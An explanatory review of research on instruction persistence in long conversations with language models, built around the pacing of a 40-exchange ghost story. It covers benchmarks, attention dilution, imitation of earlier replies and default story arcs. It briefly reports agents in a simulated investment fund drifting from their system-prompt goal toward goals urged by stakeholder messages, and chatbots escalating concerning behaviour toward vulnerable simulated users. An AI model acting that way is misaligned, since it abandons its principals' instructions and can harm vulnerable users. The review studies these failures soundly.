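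The scores are weighted percentages of correct content. The paper reports an average gain of 13.9 points from GPT-5.5's replies, but the gains in the table average 7.5. In the first row, deleting the models' own replies didn't help, so the gain came from having good replies in their place. Perhaps GPT-5.5 had repeated or used the fact mentioned in passing, so that it came up again in the conversation. In the second row, models scored about 14 points higher with GPT-5.5's replies and just as high with no replies, so the harm came from their own replies.

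Stronger models' scores dropped less when the conversation history contained their own replies. On changing values, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 87.8 with its own replies and 88.0 with GPT-5.5's, while Kimi K2.5 in reasoning mode scored 43.0 with its own and 73.0 with GPT-5.5's. A test with a fixed history can therefore hide a weakness that users would encounter, though less so with a strong model.

Scoring only the last reply makes a decline harder to detect, though researchers can still compare last replies from short and long conversations. Each ComplexIF task contributes only one conversation length, so differences in difficulty between tasks also affect the comparison. Scoring all 50 replies shows the decline within a single conversation.

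The choice of models probably isn't the main reason the two tests' results differ. The longer test used mostly open-weight models, some of them very small, and ComplexIF included several stronger ones. But GPT-oss-120B was in both. In the longer test, it lost 35.5 points over 50 exchanges under a single rule, while ComplexIF found no consistent decline within any model as a rule grew older.

Conversation length and history together seem the most likely explanation. Nobody has yet separated their effects in these two benchmarks. Doing so would require running ComplexIF's tasks for 50 exchanges with each model's own replies in the history.

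### Ending the conversation when the user loses patience

Testing a model over a fixed number of exchanges is a little artificial, since people leave when a chatbot keeps getting things wrong. *One Battle After Another* (Jia, Shen and colleagues, 2025) instead ends each conversation after three failed replies in a row. Until then, the scripted user changes topics, returns to old ones, and adds, alters or removes rules. Across 150 conversations, GPT-5's lasted 19.3 exchanges on average, 14.1 of them fully correct, and its longest error-free run averaged 8.8 exchanges. Llama-4-Maverick's conversations averaged 8.1 exchanges, 3.9 of them fully correct.

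Conversations ended most often around exchanges 4 to 5 and 11 to 12, which overlaps with the range where ComplexIF found nothing. This isn't strong evidence against ComplexIF, because the rules also change and accumulate as the conversation continues. The endings around exchanges 4 to 5 also reflect the stopping rule, since no conversation can end before its third exchange.

Every conversation ends with three failures in a row, which lowers two of the scores. Jia and colleagues report that no model recovered from more than 30% of its errors, meaning that the next reply was fully correct. But the first two of the three final failures are always followed by another error, so a model that made two other mistakes and corrected both immediately would still score only 50% for that conversation. The final failures also limit the share of correct replies. A conversation of 19 exchanges can't have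 more than 16, or 84%, so GPT-5's average of 66.4% is better than it looks. Recovery still matters for pacing, because someone whose story has sped up once wants to know whether it will slow down again without help. On this evidence, it often won't.

### A loss of quality with nothing to remember

Models can get worse in conversation even when they have no earlier instruction to follow. In *TURNWISE*, Graf, Pyatkin and colleagues (2026) placed up to seven related but self-contained exchanges before ordinary requests. A judge compared the model's reply in conversation with the same model's reply to the request alone. If the earlier exchanges made no difference, each kind of reply should win half the time.

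The reply in conversation won 40.2% of comparisons for GPT-5 Chat and 47.6% for GPT-5.2. Qwen 3 8B did slightly better in conversation, winning 53.2%. The longest of these conversations had about 4,700 tokens, so a full context window can't explain the lower scores. The earlier replies came from a 2023 version of GPT-4, and Graf and colleagues acknowledge that the quality of such replies affects the scores, so a newer model may have been following a weaker example. Training an early version of Olmo 3 7B on 10,000 extra synthetic conversations raised its win rate from 30.1% to 42.9%.

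These scores measure the general quality of a reply. They don't show whether a model kept to a rule, and they are even less informative about pace. They are still a reason to read other results with caution. If a story grows duller between exchanges 2 and 8, the model may no longer be following what the user asked for, or it may write less well in a conversation.

### When the user says "faster now"

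This section has so far mostly covered persistence, which means continuing to follow an instruction that is still in force. Users also change their minds, and a model can then relapse, which means returning to an instruction the user has revoked. If the user in the ghost story example says "faster now" at exchange 20 and the story is slow again by exchange 26, the model has both failed to persist with the new instruction and relapsed into the old one.

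In the schedules with replacements, Canaverde and colleagues had the user explicitly revoke the old rule, for instance by telling the model to forget all earlier constraints, and then state a new one. Average accuracy immediately returned to the high level of the first exchange, but then often fell faster than it had after the first rule. Relapse into the old rule may be part of the reason, but the model could also have stopped following the new rule without returning to the old one. The judge checked only the new rule, so the scores don't show whether the model relapsed.

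One could settle this with the existing replies by measuring the share that still satisfy the revoked rule after a replacement, then subtracting the share that satisfy it when nobody has asked for it. The researchers kept only rules that models usually break unless told to follow them, so the share to subtract should be fairly low.

Pace is harder to test because models have default paces. Suppose a user first asks for a fast story, later asks for a slow one, and the story speeds up again. The model may have gone back to following the first instruction, or it may have drifted toward a fast default. To tell which, testers need to compare these conversations with ones in which the user never asked for a fast story.

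"Faster now" is also a much vaguer message than an order to forget every earlier rule. It changes the pace, but the model has to work out whether the ghost must still wait until exchange 30 and whether scenes should still last eight exchanges. If dread rises evenly, it is at about 5 at exchange 20. If "faster" then means doubling the rate, dread reaches 9 at exchange 30, just when the ghost may first appear, leaving no room to build in the last ten exchanges.

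The closest test of this kind of updating is one of the six task types in the benchmark by Ye and colleagues. In one example, a monthly price goes from 99 to 79 to 129 and back to 99 over 38 exchanges, the annual discount also changes several times, and the user finally asks for the complete price list. The model must recalculate the annual price from the latest monthly price and discount. The best model, Grok 4.5, scored 90.0% on these tasks and the weakest scored 19.6%. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 53.8%, despite doing well on most of the other types, and in one case it reported a price that the user had already replaced. Tracking prices differs from following a change of pace, but both require the model to follow the newest instruction over an older one that is still in the conversation.

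### How close the benchmarks come to pacing

None of the five benchmarks scores a rate, a duration or the timing of an event over a conversation.

| Benchmark | Exchanges | Earlier replies | Replies scored | Nearest thing to a trajectory-level item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canaverde and colleagues | 50 | The model's own | All | A "fast-paced" rule, checked in each reply |
| *ComplexIF* | Up to 10 | Fixed | Last | Items about earlier replies, which the researchers removed |
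| Ye and colleagues | 12 to 76 | Own or fixed, by type of task | Last | Holding back an action until a condition is met |
| Jia and colleagues | Until three failures in a row | The model's own | All | None, though endurance describes the whole conversation |
| Graf and colleagues | Up to 8 | Fixed | Last | None |

The rule in the first row requires a "fast-paced, engaging" style, and a judge decides whether each answer has it. A model could satisfy the rule with short, lively sentences even if nothing happens in the story.

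ComplexIF originally included criteria about a particular earlier reply, or about whether the model did something "throughout the conversation". The researchers removed these criteria, 462 of about 10,500, because they could not be judged from the last reply alone. Most would probably not have tested pacing anyway, because a requirement to do the same thing throughout a conversation applies to each turn separately.

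The tasks about holding back an action most resemble the ban on the ghost. In one, the user lists the formal events that justify quarantining a batch of medicine. The user then provides only weaker evidence, such as a screenshot and an unsigned draft, and asks for a list of quarantine actions because a director wants one. The model should report what is known and leave out the actions. Scores on these tasks ranged from 49.8% to 64.8%, with Claude Opus 4.6 scoring highest. Extra reasoning helped less here than on any other type of task. Some replies stated that there would be no quarantine for now but still listed the actions under notes. A model telling a story can break the spirit of a ban in the same way if it keeps the ghost unseen at exchange 12 but has a cold hand grip the heir's shoulder.

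The analogy has limits. These conversations last only 12 to 15 exchanges, and the model waits for an event it can recognise, whereas in the ghost story it must wait for a certain number of exchanges to pass. The condition also never comes true in these tasks, so a model that always held back would do well on the central requirement. In the ghost story, that model would never show the ghost.

Between May and July 2026, Ye and colleagues also tested some of the newest models in this group of studies. GPT-5.5 got everything right in 41.1% of its replies, Grok 4.5 in 39.9%, Kimi K3 in 35.9% and Claude Opus 4.7 in 30.4%. The researchers chose the 209 tasks from 1,340 candidates partly for their difficulty, so models should do better in ordinary conversations. Newer models may well do better too.

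### Why good scores on per-turn constraints don't settle the matter

A model could score perfectly on per-turn constraints and still get the pace wrong, since every reply in the rushed ghost story could satisfy such rules. It can keep writing in the second person by copying the form of its last reply, but to raise dread evenly, it has to depart from that reply by the right amount.

A model can keep the right pace without a perfect score, even if it forgets a word limit. Replies can also miss their target dread levels while dread still rises at about the requested rate overall. Suppose dread follows the requested path except from exchange 9 through exchange 32, where it is alternately 1.5 points too high and 1.5 too low. A checker that allows an error of one point would fail 24 of the 40 replies. Yet over the whole story, dread rises by 0.20 points per exchange, close to the 0.21 requested,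 though the user may dislike the swings between replies.

The benchmarks show how often models lapse, and a lapse could do more damage to a story than to a series of separate answers. A model that forgets to be snarky in one reply can be snarky again in the next, so only one reply is worse. But if it lets the heir hear the ghost's victim scream behind the wall too early, the next reply has to continue from that event.

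A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. It assumes that a model's adherence to the requested pace starts at 100% and falls evenly by 26 points over 50 exchanges, the average drop for a single rule, and that each lapse permanently adds one extra point of dread. Over 40 exchanges there would be about four lapses, and dread would reach 9 at around exchange 30, ten exchanges early. With the best model's drop of 10.5 points, it would reach 9 at about exchange 34. Both assumptions are guesses, since nobody has measured adherence to a pace in this way, but the calculation shows how a model that follows the requested pace at nearly every exchange could still end up well ahead of the story its user asked for.

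## Why instructions lose force as a conversation grows

Most of the decline that Canaverde and colleagues measured happened while the rule was still in the model's context. Researchers have proposed two main explanations. One is that the rule gets a smaller share of the model's attention as the text grows. The other is that the model imitates its earlier replies, including the faulty ones. A model's tendency toward certain kinds of story may also lead it away from the instructions.

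### A fixed total of attention

Most chatbots run on a transformer, a type of network that looks back over all the earlier text before it chooses each new token. Each of its many attention heads gives every earlier token a score s, and a function called softmax turns the scores into weights:

aⱼ = exp(sⱼ) / Σₖ exp(sₖ)

The attention weights always add up to 1, so every new token takes some weight from the old ones. For example, if a request for slowly rising dread takes up 100 tokens and each exchange adds 400, the request becomes a smaller share of the conversation with every exchange.

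| Exchanges since the request | Request's share, equal scores | Request's share if its tokens score 3 higher |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 83% |
| 10 | 2.4% | 33% |
| 40 | 0.6% | 11% |

A token that scores 3 higher gets about 20 times the weight. An attention head can therefore counter the dilution, but the request's share of attention still falls if the advantage is fixed. Keeping that share at 20% after 40 exchanges would take an advantage of about 3.7, so the formula doesn't imply that a model must lose track of a request over the length of the ghost story.

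### The evidence for attention decay

Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, had two copies of a chatbot talk to each other for eight exchanges, each with its own system prompt. To test a chatbot told to answer in French, they went back to each exchange, replaced the other side's message with a set question and scored the new answer with a program. Over 200 conversations, LLaMA2-chat-70B gradually stopped following its instruction, and GPT-3.5's score fell by about 10%. Attention decay alone doesn't explain why LLaMA2 also began to follow the other copy's instruction, which it could only have picked up from that copy's messages.

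The researchers then tracked one attention head in the smaller LLaMA2-7B. The system prompt's share of attention dropped sharply between replies but stayed almost level while the model wrote each one. If dilution were the only cause, the share would fall steadily with every token, so something else must contribute, perhaps the difference between the user's text and the model's own. Li and colleagues acknowledge showing only that drift and attention decay occur together.

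Their correction, split-softmax, raises the system prompt's share of attention in every head. If the share is π, the method replaces it with πᵏ, where k is between 0 and 1, and scales down the remaining weights so that the total is still 1. With k = 0.5, a share of 2.4% becomes about 16%, and 0.6% becomes about 8%. Stronger settings kept LLaMA2 closer to its instructions but lowered its score on a test of general knowledge. When split-softmax and repeating the system prompt lowered that score by similar amounts, split-softmax worked better early in the conversation and repetition worked better later. The method's success is weak evidence about why the model lapses, since extra attention to an instruction might help whatever the cause.

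*A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers* (Xiang, 2026) provides more direct evidence, though only for models of up to 1.5 billion parameters. Xiang gave a model two different prompts, followed each with the same human-written text, and measured how far apart the model's internal states remained. Beyond the first layers, the difference shrank roughly as t^(−α), where t is the number of tokens since the prompt and α is between about 0.55 and 0.7. At ten times the distance from the prompt, 20% to 28% of the difference remains. When Xiang raised the prompt's attention scores by just enough to cancel the dilution, α in a late layer of one model fell from 0.65 to 0.25. The same boost to a different stretch of text lowered it only to 0.53, so dilution of the prompt causes forgetting in these small models. Xiang also found that raw attention weights are a poor guide to how much information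 a model takes from its prompt, which weakens the earlier evidence from LLaMA2-7B.

In one of Xiang's tests, a small Qwen model had to answer only in French while the user asked eight times in English for the next chapter of a story. The model stayed in French throughout in 78% of conversations, and in 84% to 91% when its attention to the instruction was boosted. With 32 conversations per setting, this difference is only a trend. A constant boost worked about as well as one that grew with the conversation, so the instruction may have had too little weight from the start.

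Later papers mostly treat attention decay as one cause among several. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) calls it a hypothesised contributor, and *Rhea* (2025) lists dilution alongside early errors that spread and a gradual shift of focus toward local content.

Xiang's theorem suggests the second explanation, that a prompt's late effects travel through the text it has already produced. For a transformer of L layers with bounded scores and a prompt of P tokens, the prompt's direct influence, given the text written since, is at most of order P(log t)^(L−1)/t. This doesn't prove the explanation, because the bound applies to each new token separately and many small influences could still add up. The bound is also far too loose to predict anything at the lengths Xiang measured. Xiang tested the explanation on text that models wrote freely. After 512 tokens, a simple classifier could still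 identify the language the prompt had used from the recent text, with an accuracy of 81% to 84%, but it could no longer identify which of two genres the prompt had set. If pace behaves like language, a slow story will stay slow largely because of the slow text already written.

### The model's own replies as precedent

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) most cleanly separates the effect of a conversation's length from the effect of its content. The researchers gave models a list of words, each with a number. At every exchange the user named a word, and the model added its number to a running total. The researchers then replaced the model's earlier answers with a history containing a chosen share of errors. With a fully correct history, models of more than 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect at exchange 100, so length alone did them little harm.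 Their accuracy fell as the share of errors rose. Sinha and colleagues suggest that a model trained to produce the most likely continuation of a text will follow mistakes with more mistakes. Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering kept their accuracy even when every earlier answer was wrong.

In *The Cost of Conversation*, Suresh, Sonale and colleagues (2026) asked 18 models more than 10,000 questions about short videos. Each question came with two to seven clues, given in one paragraph, in one list, or one per exchange. The video frames stayed in the context throughout. Models kept 97.0% of their paragraph accuracy when the clues came in a list, but only 75.2% when the clues were spread over several exchanges. Spreading out the clues lowered every model's accuracy compared with the list, from 3.9 percentage points for o3 to 20.6 for InternVL3.5-8B.

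That drop could come from splitting the question as well as from the model's replies, so the researchers edited the replies in a subset of 3,218 questions and had the models answer again. The table gives the percent accuracy of two of the six models.

| Earlier replies in the history | Qwen3-VL-8B | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own | 44.6 | 48.2 |
| None | 50.8 | 53.8 |
| "Noted." each time | 47.1 | 55.1 |
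| The same wrong answer each time | 15.7 | 46.0 |

Deleting the replies helped all six models, but it also shortened the text. The last two rows are a better test of content because they have the same number of replies and differ only in what the replies contain. After a history of "Noted." replies, Kimi-VL-A3B often followed that precedent, giving "Noted." as its final answer to 2,126 of the 3,218 questions.

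The earlier replies also made models rely less on the video. When the clues came in one paragraph, hiding the frames that contained the evidence lowered seven models' scores by an average of 15.0 points more than hiding the same number of other frames. After a conversation, the difference was 5.7 points, and deleting the earlier replies brought it back to 13.7. Similarly, a model can still read a request for slow dread at exchange 25, but it may rely on what it has already written instead.

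Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026) found in *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* that 14.3% of GPT-5.2's replies in ordinary chats wrongly carried over something from an earlier reply. The most common fault was sticking with an earlier narrative or task after the user had changed it. In one story, the user introduced a new location and the model confused it with an old one. For the three most common kinds of fault, the researchers replaced the earlier replies with unrelated text of the same length and regenerated the faulty replies. All of those faults disappeared. Length alone was therefore not enough to cause them, but the design partly guaranteed this result, since unrelated text contains no earlier mistake to repeat.

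### Drift inherited from another model

*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of precedent in a simulated investment fund. The system prompt told a model to maximise profit, while messages from stakeholders urged it to favour the environment. GPT-4o-mini drifted toward the environmental goal, but newer models showed almost no drift over 30 steps. However, Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash continued to drift when they took over GPT-4o-mini's transcript after 30 steps. Models that reason before acting resisted better, though only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to maximising profit. Since the newer models had stayed on goal through 30 steps of their own decisions, the content of the transcript, rather than its length, must explain most of the difference.

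A longer transcript seems to strengthen a bad precedent. In another version, GPT-4o-mini had to reduce emissions for 16 or 32 steps and then switch to pursuing profit, and a newer model replaced it ten steps after the switch. Most models drifted more after the longer transcript, and only GPT-5.1 consistently recovered from it. The effect also depends on the task, as most models recovered when they had to rank emergency room patients.

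Many of the models that failed in the longer test still followed the goal when they invested new money. They bought profitable stocks but didn't sell the environmental ones they had inherited, so their portfolios still didn't match the goal.

### Why errors in pace may compound

None of these studies scored the pace of a story, so applying them to the ghost story is an inference. A model that forgets a format rule spoils one reply, but if it raises the dread too far, the next reply starts from that higher level. The dread then stays too high even if every later increase is the right size, as with the inherited portfolio.

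A simple equation shows how much depends on this. Let eₜ be the excess of dread over the requested path at exchange t. Each reply adds a small overshoot ε and keeps a share ρ of the previous excess:

eₜ = ρeₜ₋₁ + ε

If each exchange overshoots by ε = 0.1 points, the excess never goes above 0.1 when ρ = 0, as with a format rule. When ρ = 0.9, it levels off at ε/(1 − ρ), or one point. When ρ = 1, it reaches three points after 30 exchanges and keeps growing. *Drift No More?* (2025) found that drift levelled off in rewriting tasks and in a more realistic multi-turn benchmark, which fits a ρ below 1. A story probably keeps more of the excess because the model can't take back events, although it can reduce the tension, for example by revealing that a noise in the cellar was a cat.

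The result is worse if the model copies the size of the last increase as well as the level. Suppose the first increase is the correct 0.21 points and each later one is 5% larger than the one before. No single step would look wrong, but dread would reach 9 at about exchange 23.

The closest experimental support comes from a counting task. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) reports that inserting blocks of text disrupted a running count far more than the local work at each step. Dread in a story is like the count in that each level builds on the previous one.

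### Telling the causes apart

The two explanations make different predictions about a story that has begun to rush. A researcher could test them by stopping the story at exchange 25, changing one thing and generating the next few replies.

| Change at exchange 25 | If the request has lost weight | If earlier replies set the precedent |
|---|---|---|
| Swap the replies for evenly paced ones of equal length | The story soon speeds up again | The story keeps the even pace |
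| Insert a long passage with no bearing on the story | The story rushes more | Little changes |
| Raise attention to the request, as split-softmax does | The pace improves clearly | The pace improves less |

Repeating the request would be a poor test, because it both gives the request more weight and places it after the faulty replies. Existing, unedited transcripts might help. If precedent matters, the gap in pace between conversations that happen to start a little fast and those that start slowly should keep growing. A preference learned in training should show from the first few exchanges, when there is little text to dilute the request or to imitate.

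### Current models

Much less is known about attention decay in current models than in old ones. Outsiders can't inspect the attention of closed models, and Xiang's proof doesn't cover sliding-window attention, which reads only the most recent text, or attention without softmax. Some newer designs, such as Qwen3-Next, replace part of the standard attention. The near-perfect sums at exchange 100 and the lack of drift over 30 steps suggest that length alone does little damage to large models when the task is explicit. The best model in the 50-exchange benchmark still got worse at following even a single rule, but its earlier lapses stayed in the history, so that result doesn't isolate the effect of length.

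The evidence that precedent still matters is stronger. GPT-5.4's accuracy in the video test was 11.5 points lower when the clues came one at a time than when they came in a list, although some of that loss may come from splitting the question. Reasoning often helps, as o3's small loss and the Qwen3 sums show, but it may help less with pace. Sinha and colleagues observed that the reasoning models did each sum without referring back to their earlier answers, but a storyteller has to refer back because the next scene must follow from the last one.

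## Where conversations and stories go when nobody steers

A user who asks for a slow story wants the model to leave its default course, the path its replies would take over many turns if nobody steered them. Researchers have studied default courses mainly in stories that a model writes in a single reply and in conversations between two models. The ghost story has 40 exchanges and a human player, so the findings apply to it only indirectly.

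### Early climaxes in GPT-4's film plots

In *Are Large Language Models Capable of Generating Human-Level Narratives?*, Tian, Huang and colleagues (2024) compared the plots of recent films with plots that GPT-4 wrote from the same genres and opening situations. They chose lesser-known films and changed the names so that GPT-4 couldn't recall the originals. Annotators marked five turning points in each plot: an opportunity, a change of plans, a point of no return, a major setback and the climax. Three people read each of the 440 plots, which averaged about 700 words.

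The first three turning points came at similar places in both sets, but the setback and the climax came earlier in GPT-4's plots. In a ghost story paced this way, the heir would confront the ghost too soon, and many of the remaining exchanges would cover the aftermath.

GPT-4's plots were also less intense. GPT-4 chose three adjectives for the main character's feelings in each sentence, and a published word list gave each adjective a score for arousal, or emotional intensity. The human plots scored higher throughout, and the gap widened from the midpoint onward. GPT-4 chose the adjectives for both its own plots and the human ones, which may have affected the scores. Unlike the rushed ghost story, GPT-4's plots seem by default to reach the confrontation early and without much dread.

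Tian and colleagues also sorted the plots by the rise and fall of the main character's fortunes, and tested whether GPT-4 could write a particular shape on request.

| Course of the character's fortunes | Share of human plots | Share of GPT-4 plots | Success when requested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fall, then recovery | The most common | More than half | 71% |
| Steady rise | 4.4% | 13.0% | 57% |
| Steady fall | 14.6% | 1.3% | 33% |
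| Fall, rise, fall | 9.3% | 1.7% | 64% |

Across all seven shapes, GPT-4 produced the requested one 54% of the time. It did best on the shape it used most by default and badly on the steady fall, which it almost never wrote unasked. But it produced a fall, rise and fall (last row) fairly reliably on request, even though it rarely wrote one by default. The shapes a model writes by default therefore only partly predict which ones a user can get by asking.

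### How soon a story gives away its ending

The GPT-4 in that study dates from June 2023. Sui, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Spoiler Alert*, tested much newer models with a measure of tension based on how hard the ending is to predict. It works as follows:

1. A program splits the story into sentences and stops at points between 10% and 99% of the way through, skipping points that follow a very short sentence.
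2. At each point, the language model Qwen3-32B reads the story so far and describes how it will end. It does this 100 times independently.
3. A smaller model, Qwen3-8B, compares each prediction with the rest of the real story and answers yes or no to whether they match.
4. The share of "no" answers is the no-rate at that point.

In John Updike's "Snowing in Greenwich Village", a married man walks a woman home and she shows him her apartment. With 91% of the story revealed, 45 of the 100 predictions were still wrong.

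Three averages summarise each story. The mean no-rate averages every point, and the late no-rate averages only the last fifth of the story. Retention is the average share of a local peak that remains at the lowest of the next ten points. If the no-rate peaks at 0.8 and the lowest of the next ten points is 0.4, retention for that peak is 50%.

The table compares these figures with scores from EQ-Bench, a popular creative-writing benchmark in which Claude Sonnet 4 marks stories against 22 criteria.

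| Stories | Mean no-rate | Late no-rate | Retention | EQ-Bench score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *The New Yorker* | 0.765 | 0.607 | 52% | 78.6 |
| Amateur, curated | 0.693 | 0.311 | 39% | 60.9 |
| Amateur, uncurated | 0.656 | 0.375 | 35% | 45.8 |
| Ten top-ranked models | 0.630 | 0.215 | 23% | 81.9 |

In the last fifth of a story, the predictions matched about 79% of the time for the models' stories and 39% of the time for *The New Yorker*'s. The EQ-Bench judge still gave the models' stories a higher average score. The margin of error on the magazine's score is wide enough that the two averages could be equal, but the judge didn't penalise the models for their predictable endings. The models' stories also scored higher on the eight criteria closest to tension, such as reader engagement and surprise.

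Story length doesn't explain the difference in late no-rates. The models' stories were much shorter on average, but when Sui and colleagues divided all the stories into four groups by length, *New Yorker* stories had the highest late no-rate in every group and the models' stories had the lowest.

Other problems are harder to dismiss. The predicting model may guess endings more easily when a model with similar habits wrote them. The study's checks with human readers can't rule this out because they used only model-written stories. Five experts rated the tension of six stories, and their ratings had a rank correlation of 0.66 with the no-rate, but with so few stories the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from −0.50 to 1. The judge was also least reliable in the last third of a story, where reliability matters most. Its kappa with the human majority there was only 0.27, compared with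 0.50 among the humans. One reason may be that the judge was told to accept a similar emotional arc as a match, whereas the humans had to find the same event.

Amateur stories had a late no-rate between 0.31 and 0.38, much closer to the models' 0.215 than the magazine stories' rate was. Some of the large gap may therefore reflect the magazine's preference for open endings. The evidence that models settle their stories early is fairly good, but the size of the difference is uncertain.

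On the same 32 prompts, the late no-rate also varied by model, from 0.137 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 0.329 for GPT-5.2. When the models first wrote a detailed plan of what to reveal and what to withhold, the rates rose to 0.340 and 0.443. This gain needs a better human check, because when human verdicts replaced the judge's on the six stories that people read, the planned stories looked more predictable than the unplanned ones.

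One plausible cause, suggested in *Towards Human-Level Book-Writing Capability* (2026), is that developers train assistants to resolve uncertainty and give information directly, while fiction often has to keep questions open. Tian and colleagues suspect that preference training pushes models toward positive outcomes. Neither study tested its explanation.

A story can resolve early without more happening in every sentence. *How LLMs Build Fictional Worlds* (2026) divided stories into ten sections and found that, in every section, four models wrote more than human authors about space as characters perceive it. Only GPT-4.1 matched or exceeded the human level for space in which characters act. This is weak evidence about pace, but it fits a story that describes the cellar at length and still reveals the ghost too soon.

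### Two models left to talk

When two models talk to each other, no person is there to steer the conversation. In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) had pairs of models debate 20 controversial topics, such as school uniforms and the death penalty, for 20 turns. They instructed one model to support a view and the other to oppose it. The two sides were either copies of the same model (self-play) or different models (mixed play). Another model, GPT-OSS-20B, scored the traits of each message.

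The debates became friendlier over time, even though the two sides had opposing instructions.

| Trait | First three turns | Last three turns |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the previous message (−1 to 1) | 0.28 | 0.69 |
| Rebuttal (share of the message) | 0.16 | 0.06 |
| Positivity | 0.16 | 0.48 |
| Negativity | 0.31 | 0.13 |
| Hedging | 0.39 | 0.10 |

Agreement rose for all six models that the paper lists separately, including Grok 4.1, the most argumentative. Some of the rise could come from the opening instructions having less effect as the conversation got longer. Friendlier messages didn't always mean that a model had changed its position. When the models filled in a questionnaire after each turn, Gemini, GPT and Qwen tended to move toward neutral answers, but Grok kept a strongly supportive stance.

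Many of the debates also became repetitive. For the GPT, Gemini and Nemotron models, word overlap between consecutive turns rose to between 0.67 and 0.85, on a scale where 1 means identical wording. For Grok and Claude, it reached only about 0.2. In one debate about school uniforms, Gemini Flash Lite and GPT-4o mini ended up exchanging compliments and thanks, with almost no argument left. These results show conversations slowing down when nobody adds anything new, but they don't measure pacing in a story, because a debate has no plot.

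Ko and Geiping call the places where conversations settle "attractors". In the mathematics of systems that change over time, an attractor is a state, or set of states, that a system moves toward from many starting points. To look for attractors, the researchers converted each model's last message into a list of 384 numbers representing its content and style, then checked whether the lists from different models were separate from one another.

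The paper's main evidence is weaker than it looks. Its separation score divides the average squared distance between two models' endpoints by the spread of one model's own endpoints, and the paper treats any value above 1 as a sign of separation. But the average squared distance equals the sum of the two models' spreads plus the squared distance between their centres, so the score can't fall below 1 even if the two groups coincide. Clustering by model was weak on a different test, with a score of 0.07 on a scale from −1 to 1. The trait scores are better evidence that models have habits of their own.

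Models can pick up those habits from their partners. The researchers measured transfer as a model's average score for a trait when paired with a given partner, minus its average in self-play. Claude Haiku 4.5 often comments on the conversation itself, for instance by asking whether the two sides have really tested their agreement. Its partners' share of such commentary rose by 0.15 on average. Flattery spread most from Gemini Flash Lite (0.12), Qwen 3.5 (0.10) and GPT-4o mini (0.08). Grok lowered its partners' agreement by 0.28, so a combative partner can limit how much a debate softens.

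If people have a similar influence, the direction a chatbot takes by default depends on who is playing. A user whose heir keeps provoking the ghost might hold off the drift toward friendliness, while one whose heir thanks every servant might speed it up. The study doesn't test this, since both sides were models, most of them small ones from 2025.

### Conversations that escalate

Some conversations escalate rather than become calmer. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026) scored concerning behaviour by chatbots in 810 simulated mental health conversations and found four patterns. Concerning behaviour barely escalated in the first, built up gradually in the second, rose right after the first turn and stayed high in the third, and rose and then subsided in the fourth. The mix of patterns varied with the chatbot and with the simulated user's vulnerability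 and intent, so it makes little sense to speak of one default for every model and every kind of user.

Companion chatbots may escalate because of how their characters are written. In *Caught in a Mafia Romance* (2026), a researcher asked a chatbot how old it was, and the exchange quickly took on intimate undertones. This is a single anecdote, but it suggests that a character's written profile can set the direction of a conversation before the user has asked for one.

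Many tests of escalation can't show how a conversation develops by default because the simulated user does the escalating. *CoMPASS* (2026), a benchmark about unhealthy attachment to chatbots, instructs its simulated user to keep pressing even when the chatbot objects or suggests talking to real people. This is a reasonable way to test whether a chatbot gives in, but the pressure heavily influences the course of the conversation.

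Designers sometimes set the timing of escalation by rule instead of relying on the model's default. *Simulating Couple Conflict* (2026) describes a training program for therapists in which two simulated partners argue. Its rules forbid escalation through turn 5, force it at turn 7 if none has occurred, and end it after two consecutive turns. The designers wanted trainees to hear the background before facing a conflict. The rules don't show which way the models would have erred without them.

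### Steering against a preference

A user's request may oppose a model's default, and later messages may push either way. In *Model vs. User*, Liscio, Arzberger and colleagues (2026) studied this situation with values instead of pacing. Each of their ten scenarios puts two values in conflict. In one, the user is considering leaving a stable job for a less predictable one with more freedom, which sets self-direction against security. In another, the user must decide whether to spend a limited budget on their own department or on the whole organisation, which sets power against universalism (concern for everyone's welfare).

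The researchers steered the assistant toward one value while a second model, playing the user, pushed toward the same value or the opposite one. Each conversation lasted ten exchanges. Without steering, all three assistants (Qwen3-14B and two Llama 3.1 models) favoured self-direction and universalism.

To score each reply, the researchers used a linear probe, a simple formula trained to estimate from a model's internal activations which values a text expresses. If zᵃ is the standardised score for the value that the model favours by default and zᵇ is the score for the opposing value, the alignment at exchange t is

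Aₜ = zₜᵃ − zₜᵇ

A positive number means that the reply leans toward the default value. Two measures summarise a conversation of T exchanges:

Temporal effect = (1/T) Σ Aₜ

Net drift = A_T − A₁

The temporal effect is the average alignment, and the net drift is the change from the first reply to the last. The researchers compared four ways of steering the assistant, two that use prompts and two that change its activations. With three assistants, two pairs of values and two ways to set the user against the assistant, this gave 48 cases in which the two sides pushed for different values. The temporal effect was positive in 39 of them, so the conversation usually stayed on the side of the model's default value, whether the user or the assistant was pushing for it.

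Liscio and colleagues conclude that the model's bias decides which side prevails. The 39 cases support a more cautious conclusion, because the average is already positive when nobody pushes. If two equal pushes cancelled out, the average would return to that starting point and count as a win for the default. The cases therefore show that a push away from the default usually failed to overcome the combination of the default and an opposing push, but not that a push toward the default is stronger than a push away from it.

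An average can also make a brief effect look lasting. In one set of conversations, a system prompt told Qwen3-14B to emphasise self-direction while the user argued for security. Alignment was 2.10 in the first reply, fell to between 0.1 and 0.4 in the second and stayed there. If the last nine replies averaged 0.25, the average for the whole conversation would be about 0.44, and the first reply would account for almost half of it. The net drift of −1.96 shows the drop.

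Sometimes a conversation reverses direction. When both the system prompt and the user favoured power, Llama-3.1-8B moved toward power for three or four exchanges, then turned back and favoured universalism by the seventh. Suppose, with invented figures, that alignment is −0.6 (toward power) for six exchanges and 0.3 (toward universalism) for the next four. The average of −0.24 would make steering toward power look successful, even though the conversation ended on the side of universalism.

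Net drift also has a weakness, because it depends only on the first and last replies. This would matter in the ghost story. Besides the two earlier transcripts, the table includes the even story told in reverse.

| Transcript | Average dread | Net drift |
|---|---|---|
| Even | 5 | +8 |
| Rushed | 8 | +8 |
| Even, in reverse order | 5 | −8 |

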